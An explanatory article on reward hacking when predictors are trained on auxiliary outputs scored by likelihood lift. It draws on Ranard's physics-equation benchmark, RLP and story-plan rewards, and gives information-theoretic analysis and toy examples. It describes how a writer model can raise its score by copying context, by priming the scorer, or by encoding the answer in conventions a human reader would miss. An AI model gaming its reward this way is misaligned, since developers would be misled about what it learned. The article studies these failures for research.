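# Reward hacking through auxiliary outputs when training predictors

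## What an auxiliary-output objective is

A predictor is a model that estimates something it cannot see, such as the next words of a text, a label or the outcome of an event. Developers sometimes have a predictor write something besides its prediction (a forecast in words, an explanation, a note to another model, a statement of confidence) and reward this extra text by how much it helps a reader or improves a score. The extra text is an auxiliary output, and the reward is an auxiliary-output objective. Such an objective has a weakness, because it rewards anything that raises the score, even if it is not an honest forecast or explanation.

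In *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, Ranard (2026) built a benchmark from recent physics and mathematics papers. In one example, a physics paper defines E as ∂l/∂u · u − l and then, on the same line, starts to define a second quantity, but a script cuts the text after "p =". GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, reads the 10,000 characters before the equation and the visible part of the equation, and guesses that the rest is l − ρ ∂l/∂ρ. The paper has the same formula, followed by a full stop. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, then reads the guess, and a program records the probability that Qwen3-8B assigns to the paper's actual formula. Ranard didn't train any model on this score, but he wanted to know whether it could safely serve as a reward. GPT-5.5 would then get a higher reward the more its guess helped Qwen3-8B predict the actual formula.

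The writer is the model that produces the auxiliary output, Z. The target, Y, is the hidden text. The scorer, J, is the model that reads Z and yields the reward, though other setups use a fixed rule instead. The context, X, is everything the scorer sees apart from Z. A budget limits the length of Z; in the physics case, it is roughly the length of the missing formula. The writer often sees more than X. Ranard's writer sees 10,000 characters of the paper, while his scorer sees only the start of the equation and the forecast, so even text copied from the paper may help the scorer.

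A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) in the light of the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole passage, which shrinks towards nothing as the passage grows, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-probability. It is zero for a certainty and more negative the less likely the text. The likelihood lift is the rise in the target's log-probability once the scorer has read Z, averaged over the T tokens of the target:

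Δ = (1/T) [log p_J(Y | X, Z) − log p_J(Y | X)]

Suppose the target has two tokens, and the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 without the forecast, but 0.8 and 0.5 after reading it. The probability of the whole target rises from 0.02 to 0.4, a factor of 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the lift is about 1.5 per token. For the formula above, GPT-5.5's forecast beat an equally long excerpt from the preceding pages by 0.345 per token, on a version of the measure that caps the penalty for any one badly predicted token.

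The logarithm also helps training when a model starts out with almost no chance of producing the reference answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward in plain probabilities then gives the model almost no signal to learn from. A log-probability reward still distinguishes a chance of one in a million from one in ten thousand.

Other groups have trained on similar scores. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) have the writer plan the next chapter of a novel, and reward the plan according to the percentage fall in the real chapter's perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability, so a lift of Δ is equivalent to a fall of 100 × (1 − e^−Δ) per cent. The scorer is a frozen copy of the writer from the start of training. The plan earns half the reward once perplexity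 falls by 0.05 per cent and the full reward at 2 per cent, which is a lift of only about 0.02 per token. This was difficult at first, and before training, a seven-billion-parameter model's plans made the real chapter slightly less likely on average. However, a threshold this low could be reached with wording that makes tokens throughout the chapter slightly more likely.

In *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a short chain of thought, then predicts only the next token of an ordinary document. Its reward is the log-probability it gives that token after the thought, minus the log-probability that a slowly updated copy of the model gives it with no thought. The same network writes the thought and scores the token. The copy is updated slowly because the reward would sink towards zero and invite "degenerate strategies" if the copy kept pace with the model, but a fixed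 copy would soon be too unlike the model for a fair comparison.

Reinforcement learning uses a score to train a model. The model produces several outputs for the same input, the reward gives each a number, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The model's rule for choosing outputs is called its policy. Training can move the policy far from where it began, so developers often subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. To calculate it here, developers take the ratio of the probability the trained model gives an output to the probability the original model gives it, then average the logarithm of that ratio over outputs the trained model produces. The divergence is zero when the two models agree. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues,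 2026) gives the standard objective for training on human feedback as the expected reward minus β times this divergence. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

### Why designers want such objectives

Much recent training in mathematics and programming uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's answer and returns a reward. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) explains that this requires a labelled set of questions and answers. Such problems are scarce and cover a narrow range. Text is plentiful, and models usually learn from it by predicting every next token. But Ranard observes that predicting most tokens does little to reward long reasoning, because much of the gain comes from learning which synonym an author prefers or how a field writes its symbols. Hidden formulas fall between labelled problems and ordinary text. A script can cut thousands of them out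 of published papers without any labelling, and a model that can do the derivation will often write a better forecast.

The case for doing without labels is stronger still where nobody could write the checking program. A novel has no correct next chapter. Gurung and Lapata collected 30 recent books, took 1,004 training examples from 22 of them (they kept the other eight for validation and testing), and needed no human ratings for the reward. A reward of this type measures how well a plan supports the chapter that the novelist wrote, and, as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes, it does so without assuming that this is the only valid story. Hatamizadeh and colleagues take the idea furthest, since their reward applies at any position in any document, web pages included. (In their experiments they rewarded one randomly chosen token per document.)

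Designers also hope for text that people can use. A person can read, argue with and check a chapter plan or a written forecast in a way they can't with a probability alone. But likelihood lift depends on how Z changes the scorer's probabilities, so a string that no human could follow gets the same reward as a clear explanation with the same effect. Readability has to come from the way the writer wrote before training, a KL penalty that keeps it close to that, or a separate term in the reward.

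### Reward hacking, and the quarrel over the word

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. In an auxiliary-output objective, the proxy is the score, and the true reward is what the designers wanted, such as a good forecast of the physics.

The paper's formal definition compares pairs of policies. J₁(π) is the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) is its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′), so that switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic,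 cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, but leaves the owner worse off because only one room is clean instead of two. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though the reward still omits the kitchen.

Safe omissions of that kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. When the set of policies is finite, some proxies are both safe and informative, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since corrected. The finite case is probably little reassurance for a language model, because it samples its words at random and training changes its probabilities in tiny steps.

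*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive", since nearly every proxy, good or bad, counts as hackable under it. Skalse and colleagues partly concede this. A proxy is hackable if it reverses the ranking of a single pair of policies, even a pair that no training run would encounter, and they write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect that likelihood lift and forecast quality rank some policies in opposite orders, but experiments are needed to show whether a writer under training would find such policies.

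The term "reward hacking" is disputed because "hacking" suggests that the model has broken something. DeepMind (2020) calls the behaviour "specification gaming" and attributes it to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. On this view, the model has done what it was rewarded for, since training strengthened the outputs that scored well and gave it no signal that its designers disliked some of them. The remedy is therefore to write a better reward.

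Wang and colleagues are less hopeful about the remedy. They also deny that the algorithm is at fault, but they treat reward hacking as a structural effect of compressing many-dimensional human aims into a simple score. Different behaviours can then get the same score, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument that a flawed evaluator cannot tell apart, and strong optimisation drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. They call this the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which organises many findings but is not a result they derive. It fits the present case well, because likelihood lift is one number, and a forecast and a copied paragraph that move the scorer equally far earn the same reward. The two views differ on whether repairs can fully solve the problem. A careful designer might completely fix a misspecified objective, but if the cause is compression, each repair narrows the gap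 between the score and the aims without closing it. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues gives some support to the compression view.

People also use "reward hacking" for two different things. The LessWrong forum post *confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a misspecified reward during training from "task gaming", where a model cheats on a task set in the prompt. Training on a misspecified reward can cause task gaming, but so can other things. A model can also exploit such a reward without cheating at any stated task, for instance by learning to flatter. The concern with auxiliary outputs is exploitation during training. Terminology can vary even within one paper. NeurIPS lists the paper by Skalse and colleagues as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), but its abstract uses the term "reward hacking".

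### Writers that know the target and writers that do not

How a writer can raise the score without doing the intended work depends mainly on what information the writer has. A forecaster has not seen the target. If it cannot work out the missing formula, it can still use its budget to copy source text that the scorer lacks, such as definitions of symbols likely to appear, which is called context copying. It can also prime the scorer with wording that improves the scorer's predictions in general but contains no information specific to this target. Ranard tests for both.

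Copying raises the score more when the writer reads a lot that the scorer doesn't, as in Ranard's benchmark. Gurung and Lapata give the writer and scorer the same information about the story, including a synopsis of the coming chapter, so the writer has little to copy that the scorer lacks. Priming can raise the score even when both read the same information. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which builds on Gurung and Lapata's reward, warns of plans that contain remarks like "the chapter is interesting" instead of specific claims, and adds a term that penalizes a plan if it also makes a random chapter from another book more likely.

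In some setups, the writer sees the answer. For example, a model may see the correct label for a film review and have to write an explanation from which a second model, the scorer, can recover the label. The writer can also encode the target here, using a convention that a human reader would not take as part of the text's meaning. It might open every explanation of a favourable review with the same harmless word. A scorer that learns this convention will predict the label perfectly, even if the explanation contains no reasons for it.

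A forecaster can reach the same position through its own reasoning. Reasoning models work at length before they write their output, and one that has settled on a confident guess can state it plainly or encode it in whatever form moves the scorer most. The scorer receives only Z, not the reasoning. This makes encoding harder to catch than copying or priming. Copying and priming carry no forecast, so a matched-budget control, which gives the scorer the same amount of another kind of text, can in principle show that the writer added nothing. But an encoded guess does carry one, so it would pass that control even if a human reader could get little out of it.

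## What the score measures, and what it cannot separate

A forecast, a copied paragraph and a priming phrase can all raise the likelihood lift, and no one can tell from the score which one the writer produced. A few lines of algebra show why, and which part of the score each one raises.

### Splitting the lift

The algebra is exact for the plain log score, summed over the target's tokens. It is only a guide for Ranard's main measure, because dividing by length gives short targets more weight, and the identity no longer holds once the penalty for badly predicted tokens is capped.

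Let p denote the true probabilities, meaning how often a given Y follows a given X, or follows X when the writer has produced a given Z. As before, p_J denotes the scorer's probabilities. E is an average over contexts, targets and auxiliary outputs.

Even a perfect predictor usually can't be certain of Y. Its average loss is the entropy H(Y | X), which is the average of −log p(Y | X). Any other scorer loses more than this, and for each target

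−log p_J(Y | X) = −log p(Y | X) + log [p(Y | X) / p_J(Y | X)]

The average of the last term is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the scorer's. So without Z, the scorer's average loss is

H(Y | X) + E[KL(p(Y | X) ‖ p_J(Y | X))]

and the same step with Z in the prompt gives

H(Y | X, Z) + E[KL(p(Y | X, Z) ‖ p_J(Y | X, Z))]

The expected lift is the first loss minus the second:

E[lift] = I(Y; Z | X) + E[KL(p(Y | X) ‖ p_J(Y | X))] − E[KL(p(Y | X, Z) ‖ p_J(Y | X, Z))]

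Here I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z). It measures how much Z reduces a perfect reader's uncertainty about the target when the reader already knows X, and it is never negative. The other two terms add up to the reduction in the scorer's own error, which can be positive or negative.

*MiCo* (2026), a paper on making image-and-text models more efficient, splits the log loss in the same way for answers of many tokens. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, derives the full identity for the case where a person corrects a model that outlines objects in images. In that case, prediction improves on average exactly when the information in the correction exceeds any increase in the model's error. A correction can therefore contain a lot of information and still make the model worse if the model fits it badly. An update can also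 help by reducing error the model already had.

Ranard describes his aim as roughly maximising the mutual information between forecast and continuation, given the partial context. That description would be accurate if the scorer's error were the same with and without Z, as it is for a perfect scorer, whose error is always zero. Qwen3-8B is a small model given fragments of theoretical physics, so its error is probably large, and a well-chosen string could reduce it substantially.

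In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) proved a theorem that favours log loss for measuring how much side information helps a perfect predictor. Their one requirement is that if the side information has no bearing on the choice between two outcomes, merging those outcomes must not increase its measured benefit. For example, a forecast that never changes the relative odds of two spellings of a symbol shouldn't look more helpful once we treat the spellings as one. With three or more possible outcomes, only the measure that comes from log loss meets this requirement, and it equals the mutual information up to a constant factor. With two outcomes, such as a favourable or unfavourable film review, other losses meet it as well. This is a good reason to prefer log loss, but the theorem compares the best possible predictions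 with and without the side information, so it doesn't account for the errors of a real scorer.

### Where derivations, priming and copying fall

Suppose that the writer sees only what the scorer sees, so that Z comes from X alone, perhaps with some random sampling. A perfect reader of X learns nothing more about Y from Z. The information term is zero, p(Y | X, Z) equals p(Y | X), and the whole lift is a fall in the scorer's error:

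E[lift] = E[KL(p(Y | X) ‖ p_J(Y | X))] − E[KL(p(Y | X) ‖ p_J(Y | X, Z))]

A correct derivation of the missing formula raises the lift by moving the scorer's probabilities towards the true ones. A remark that the passage uses the standard notation of fluid mechanics also does this, even though it derives nothing. The lift formula does not distinguish between the two.

In RLP, the method that rewards a short thought before the next token, the model samples its thought from the preceding text and the true next token comes from the document. The two are therefore independent given that text, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues note in a proof. They call their reward "information gain", but the thought adds no information about the token in Shannon's sense. Their first proposition shows that, for any given thought, the expected reward is the cross-entropy (average log loss) of the no-thought copy minus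 that of the model with the thought. Each cross-entropy is the same entropy plus a KL divergence, so the entropy cancels and the expected reward is only the fall in error, as above. Here, though, two networks make the two predictions, so some of the reward may reflect changes in the model's weights that the slow copy hasn't yet caught up with, rather than the thought.

Their second proposition concerns a model that averages its predictions over all the thoughts it might have sampled, instead of predicting from one. The expected reward is a lower bound on how far this averaged predictor beats the no-thought copy. Suppose two equally likely thoughts give the true token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The averaged prediction is 0.5, whose base-2 logarithm is −1, while the average of the two separate logarithms is −1.74. The second figure can never exceed the first, because the logarithm is concave.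 Because of this bound, a positive average reward reflects a real improvement in prediction. However, both the identity and the bound hold however the thought brings about the improvement, even if it only primes the model.

When the writer has read some text W that the scorer hasn't, as Ranard's writer has, Z can give even a perfect reader new information about the target, so the information term can be positive. That term can't exceed I(Y; W | X), the information W provides about the target beyond what X provides. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a text can't increase its Shannon information about something else.

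An excerpt from W that defines the right symbols raises the information term without any forecasting. If the budget were large enough to copy all of W, no forecast derived from W would contain more Shannon information. A forecast has an advantage over copying only when the budget is too small to copy all of W, or when the scorer can't derive the forecast from the raw pages. In the second case, the advantage is part of the scorer's error, as is priming.

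A good forecast usually raises both parts of the lift, but copying also raises the first part and priming also raises the second, so neither part measures the forecast alone.

### Information for a limited reader

Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which is why it gives no credit for a derivation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure for limited readers. It starts from a set of permitted predictors, V, such as everything that a given network could become through training. H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average loss that predictors in V can reach when they see Z. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest they can reach with no input. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

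I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, but for smaller sets it can behave very differently. The paper's example is a message encrypted with RSA, a public-key cipher. Unlimited computation would recover the plain text, so both versions contain the same Shannon information about, for example, the message's topic. But a language model can extract almost none of that information from the encrypted version and a great deal from the plain one. Decrypting the message therefore increases its usable information, although it cannot increase its Shannon information.

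Reasoning can do the same. The pages before an equation may fully determine its right-hand side, but a small model that can't do the algebra can't use them to predict it. A writer that does the algebra and writes down the result makes the information usable. This is the best argument for rewarding such writing at all. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a metric should never give a higher expected score to a change that adds no task-relevant information. That is a sensible protection against manipulated text. But if the writer and the scorer read the same pages, a derivation adds no Shannon information either, so the rule would deny credit to derivations as well as priming.

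Usable information doesn't separate derivations from priming, because a priming phrase also lowers a limited reader's loss. The theory does help with priming phrases that are the same for every target, if developers follow its definition closely. H_V(Y | ∅) is the loss of the best predictor with no input, which may not be the predictor that does best with Z. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, therefore fine-tune two copies of a model. One copy trains on the real inputs, and the other trains with every input replaced by an empty string, so that it learns the overall frequencies of the labels. A phrase that is the same for every target would then score zero, since Xu and colleagues prove that anything independent of the target has zero V-information.

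A frozen scorer doesn't meet this definition. Xu and colleagues require that a predictor in V can always choose to ignore its input, and they call this condition "optional ignorance". It ensures that extra input never hurts on average. A single frozen model has no such option. The same fixed phrase can therefore earn a positive lift on every target, and a distracting text can earn a negative lift even on average, as the untrained model's chapter plans did in Gurung and Lapata's work. (With V-information, only individual examples can come out negative, for instance when the dataset has the wrong label.)

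Some priming would remain even with a properly trained baseline. For example, a note that the author writes vectors in bold is true of only some papers. If the baseline model can't reliably detect this on its own, the note lowers its loss just as a short derivation would. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls V-information "observer-relative", which is a limitation here because what helps the observer may not be what the designer wanted. More recent theory in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) has the same gap. It measures how much structure an observer with limited computation can extract from data, as opposed to randomness that the observer could never predict. The paper stresses that the measure doesn't assess whether this structure is relevant to a particular task.

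### A choice between eight symbols

Suppose the next symbol in a formula is equally likely to be a or b, given the scorer's input. The scorer hasn't learned this and spreads its probability evenly over eight symbols. It gives the true symbol a probability of one-eighth, which is a log-probability of −3 bits (in base 2, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss).

One writer states, "It is a or b." The scorer then assigns a and b a probability of 1/2 each, so the log-probability rises to −1 and the writer gets a lift of 2 bits without forecasting anything.

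A second writer has read more of the paper. It names the more likely symbol, which is correct 90% of the time, and says the other symbol is the only alternative. If the scorer assigns probability 0.9 to the named symbol and 0.1 to the other, the average log-probability is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47.

| Text the scorer reads | Average log-probability (bits) | Lift over no text | Lift over "It is a or b" |
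|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| "It is a or b" | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| A forecast that is right 90% of the time | −0.47 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

Without any text, the scorer loses 3 bits where a perfect predictor would lose 1, so its error is 2 bits. The phrase "It is a or b" removes this error without adding information, while the forecast removes it and adds 0.53 bits of information. A writer could therefore get nearly four-fifths of the forecast's lift without forecasting anything.

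A less careful forecast can even score lower than the phrase. Suppose a writer is right 80% of the time but names only its guess, and the scorer spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the seven other symbols. The average log-probability is then about −1.28, for a lift of 1.72, so this writer scores lower than the first one despite knowing more about the answer.

Suppose instead that the true symbol follows from X by a long calculation, which the second writer gets right 90% of the time. The true uncertainty is then zero, and all 3 bits of the scorer's initial loss are its own error. The phrase still earns 2 bits and the calculation still earns 2.53, but the information term is zero for both. The scores are the same in both cases, so someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether the second writer passed on new information or did a calculation that the scorer could not.

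### The baseline defines the task

The forecast is worth 2.53 bits when measured against no text and 0.53 bits when measured against the phrase. Both figures are correct, but the first includes everything that takes the scorer from eight symbols to a confident guess, while the second includes only the choice between a and b. The second is much closer to the aim if a designer wants to reward forecasting.

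With real models too, the choice of baseline can determine whether the same forecasts count as useful. Forecasts from GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, helped Ranard's scorer more than an equally long excerpt from the paper did. He then fine-tuned a copy of the scorer to predict equations from the context alone, and used its performance on other papers as the baseline. GPT-5.5's forecasts still beat this baseline, but GPT-5.4 nano's did not.

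A developer can either subtract a baseline text's score from Z's score, or include the baseline in the scorer's prompt both with and without Z and measure what Z adds. Suppose the baseline is "It is a or b", which scores −1 bit, and Z is a writer's note that reads "probably the first of the two". Alone, the note scores about −3 bits, so subtracting the baseline's score makes it worth about −2 bits. But if both prompts already contain the baseline, the same note can be worth 0.53 bits.

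Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, recommend the second method for a related problem. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, on a network's internal representations to see whether they encode a property such as part of speech, and then subtract the score of a probe trained on the bare word. With subtraction, a representation that encodes only what the word doesn't reveal would score worse than the word itself. Hewitt and colleagues instead give both probes the word, so that the representation only has to supply what is missing. On RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, subtraction had suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. With the new method, the part-of-speech information that the word alone doesn't reveal persisted into deeper layers.

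A baseline can also subtract too much. *REV* (2022) scores an explanation of a label by what it adds to a "vacuous" explanation, which merely joins the input and the label in a sentence, so that restating the answer earns no credit. *RORA* (2024) objects that the vacuous explanation itself reveals the label, leaving almost no uncertainty for even a good explanation to remove. *RORA* treats the vacuous text as a spurious clue that the evaluating model should be unable to use, rather than conditioning on it. I think the objection is sound when the writer knows the target, because a baseline that contains the answer leaves nothing for the reasons to add.

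The difference between subtracting a baseline and giving it to the scorer is even larger in training. Hatamizadeh and colleagues sample 16 thoughts for each context and reinforce each one according to how far its reward exceeds the average of the 16. The no-thought log-probability is the same for every thought, so it cancels. They say that slowly updating the no-thought copy mitigates reward hacking, but by their formulas the copy has no effect on which thoughts training reinforces.

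In the eight-symbol example, too, subtracting 1, 2 or 3 bits from every reward changes nothing if training compares an empty string, the phrase and the forecast, because the phrase still beats the empty string by 2 bits. A subtracted baseline does matter where the reward has thresholds, as in Gurung and Lapata's scheme, because it determines which plans reach them. Without thresholds, the developer has to remove the phrase's advantage by changing what the scorer predicts before it receives Z. If the prompt already contains "It is a or b", the writer earns no reward for repeating it, only for the forecast. This removes the reward only for priming that the developer has thought of or that the scorer has learned through fine-tuning.

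## Using the budget to copy context or prime the scorer

Ranard wanted to measure how much lift a writer could get without making a forecast. His study, published in May 2026, uses 1,363 equation endings from 138 recent papers in quantum physics, high-energy theory and mathematical physics, fields he chose because he knows them. A script selected displayed equations with at least 10,000 characters of text before them, cut each one at an operator or a relation such as "=" in its middle third, and hid the remaining 50 to 400 characters. It took at most ten endings from each paper and one from each equation.

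The script also removed 17 endings that appeared word for word in the text the writer would see. It kept the many endings that partly repeat earlier text, since technical papers often reuse their own expressions. Copying can therefore be a forecast, as when a writer expects an earlier term to come back and writes it in the right place. It is a shortcut when the writer fills the space with source text without predicting how the equation ends.

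GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 nano and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote forecasts at several settings of reasoning effort. The prompt gave them the preceding 10,000 characters, asked for only the continuation, at about the hidden text's length or shorter, and did not mention a scorer. Two frozen scorers then rated the forecasts: Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion. Ranard chose scorers of such different size and origin so that a quirk of one would be unlikely to explain the results.

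### A prompt that invites copying

The scorer reads the label "First equation", then the visible part of the equation with the forecast as its ending. It then reads the label "Same equation", the visible part again, and the paper's own ending. The score depends on the probability the scorer assigns to each token of that ending.

Language models are good at continuing a text of this form. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) calls them a central copying mechanism of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. When the visible part of the equation appears again, these heads probably lead the scorer back to the forecast. Ranard did not examine the internals of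 his scorers, but the scores fit this account. In a toy example with the exact ending in the forecast slot, the average log-probability was about −0.01, or about 99% per token.

In Ranard's setup, the score doesn't include the probability of the forecast itself, so a model can't raise its score just by writing predictable text. Such text can be worthless. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes training a model with a bonus for the likelihood of its own responses. Their average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but they became repetitive and more than three times as long, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. In Ranard's setup, a repetitive forecast would be rewarded only if it made the paper's ending easier to predict.

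### Limiting the cost of one bad token

Ranard's main measure, clipLL₂, averages the scorer's log-probabilities over the target after raising any value below −2 to −2:

clipLL₂ = (1/T) Σ max(λₜ, −2), where λₜ = log p_J(yₜ | X, Z, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the target. A log-probability of −2 corresponds to a probability of about 13.5%. All tokens below that level count the same, whether the scorer assigned them a probability of one in ten or one in a million.

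He introduced the floor because a few very wrong tokens dominated the plain average. When a forecast matches the start of the true ending, the scorer becomes confident that the rest will match too. If the paper then departs from the forecast, even by writing the same terms in a different order, the next token gets a far lower probability than it would have without the forecast. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) measured a similar build-up of confidence in Pythia, a family of small open models. As a passage repeated, the probabilities of its tokens rose and the uncertainty fell, more steeply in the larger models.

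Suppose a forecast raises the log-probability of 19 of a target's 20 tokens by 0.3 each but lowers the remaining token's from −2 to −12. The total falls by 4.3, so the raw lift is about −0.22 per token. With the floor at −2, the drop on the bad token doesn't count, and the lift is about +0.29 per token, provided the other tokens started above −2.

A second toy example shows why the floor can be fairer. The paper's ending is X + A + B, and the forecast is X + B + A, which means the same thing. The scorer gives A a low probability because the forecast has B in that position, but it then gives the final B a probability of 0.993, compared with 0.644 when the slot is empty. The forecast was still useful after the mismatch, and the floor keeps the mismatch from hiding this.

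On the real equations, GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts count as helpful only when the measure includes the floor. Ranard compared them with an equally long excerpt from the paper. With Qwen3-8B as the scorer, their lift over the excerpt ranged from 0.080 to 0.108 with the floor and from −0.089 to −0.048 without it, depending on reasoning effort. The lift without the floor was also negative with Kimi K2.6 as the scorer. Removing the floor reduced GPT-5.5's lift at high effort from 0.201 to 0.134, but it stayed positive.

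Ranard chose the floor after inspecting individual tokens in small samples, so he might have picked a rule that made the results look good. To check, he also tried floors of −3 and −5 and two smooth formulas that shrink large losses. The models ranked the same each time, although with a floor of −5, nano's lowest-effort forecasts already had a slightly negative lift when scored by Kimi K2.6. A capped loss also has a drawback as a training reward: once an error reaches the cap, making it worse doesn't reduce the writer's reward any further.

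### How little of the lift depends on reasoning

With the floor at −2, every writer beat the equally long excerpt on average, whichever model did the scoring.

| Writer | Lift over excerpt, Qwen3-8B | Lift over excerpt, Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 0.201 | 0.170 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium effort | 0.184 | 0.153 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, high effort | 0.108 | 0.076 |

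More reasoning gave a higher average within each model. However, GPT-5.5 got about four-fifths of its lift with reasoning switched off. Nearly 4,800 hidden reasoning tokens per equation added only 0.035 with Qwen3-8B as the scorer and 0.038 with Kimi K2.6. Going from medium to high effort almost tripled the number of hidden reasoning tokens but added just 0.004 with Qwen3-8B as the scorer, which is within statistical noise, and the high-effort forecast scored better on only 39% of endings.

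Ranard's claim for the benchmark is about averages, and averages over 1,363 equations do rank the models sensibly. He also says the benchmark cannot distinguish a writer that derives the equation from one that is better at guessing how physicists write. For training, the size of the gain from reasoning matters. If working harder on the physics raises the score by only a few hundredths per token, even a small gain from copying or priming can compete with it.

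### Copied text, rearranged text and priming

Context copying is the most obvious shortcut Ranard names, and reasoning models already copy a great deal. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) found that they repeat long stretches of the prompt when solving problems with very long inputs. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, usually copied far more when it got such a problem wrong than when it got one right, even among problems that needed the same number of steps. The copying only wasted tokens in that setting, but a likelihood score could reward it.

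Ranard also considers reordered or restructured source text, which may use a small budget more efficiently. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) trained language models on Wikipedia articles after altering the earlier part of the text, and measured how much of its usable information (in the sense of Xu and colleagues) remained. Shuffling the sentences removed only 14 to 17% of it, and deleting every word except the nouns removed less than 15%. A writer could therefore drop the connecting words and fit the terms from a longer passage into the same number of characters. Choosing the right passage matters more, since substituting an older stretch of the same article removed 55 to 69% of the information. But these models were trained on the altered text, so a frozen scorer that had never seen such text would probably get less out of it.

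Priming requires no source text. In one version of the toy example, the scorer read only the sentence "Here are some equations involving some sums." before the start of the equation. The sentence contains none of the symbols in the answer, but it raised the score by 0.440 per token over the prompt with an empty slot. That is more than a quarter of the 1.534 gained by supplying the exact ending.

Some of this gain may come from a poor baseline. With the slot empty, the "first equation" breaks off after its equals sign, and a model inclined to copy would predict that the "same equation" breaks off there too. Replacing the empty prompt with almost anything else removes this misleading pattern. The same problem could affect every figure Ranard gives for lift over the empty prompt, so his comparisons with stronger baselines deserve more attention.

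Even so, other evidence suggests that a model can benefit from text that gives wrong answers in the right form. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) describes experiments in which models read several worked examples of a task before a new question. Correct examples helped considerably, but replacing their labels with random ones made performance only slightly worse. Most of the benefit must have come from other features of the examples, presumably including their format.

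Tying the reward to a target does not by itself prevent priming. *OPERA* (2026) uses a similar reward, based on how far a model's reasoning lowers the perplexity of a reference answer, and argues that the model therefore "cannot simply babble". This is true of text that has no effect on the reference answer's probability, but the sentence about sums affected that probability without deriving anything.

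This problem gets worse when the reward isn't tied to a hidden text. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a model writes several stories for one prompt, and each story earns a bonus based on how much it lowers the model's perplexity on the others when given first as an example. According to the paper, idiosyncratic and degenerate stories should earn little. But a story in the model's most typical style could earn a large bonus regardless of its quality, because it would help the model predict the style of the others.

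### What copied text is worth

To measure how much lift copying alone could produce, Ranard gave the scorer the text immediately before the equation instead of a forecast. The same-budget control is as long as the hidden ending plus 40 characters, and the triple-budget control is three times that length. He also measured the lift from giving the scorer the true ending, as a reference point for a perfect forecast. The comparison used GPT-5.5's high-effort forecasts, with Qwen3-8B as the scorer, on 731 endings from 74 of the papers.

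| What the scorer reads | Lift over the empty prompt | GPT-5.5's lead over it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty slot | 0 | 0.298 |
| Same-budget context | 0.096 | 0.202 |
| Triple-budget context | 0.164 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.5's forecast | 0.298 | – |
| The true ending | 0.569 | −0.271 |

The forecasts gave about half the lift of the true ending, while nearby context gave about a sixth, or over a quarter with the triple budget. GPT-5.5's lead over the triple-budget control has a standard error of 0.007, so chance can't explain it. But tripling the context added 0.068, roughly twice what GPT-5.5's reasoning added on the full set. The controls also always take the text nearest the equation, whereas a writer could search 10,000 characters for the most useful lines.

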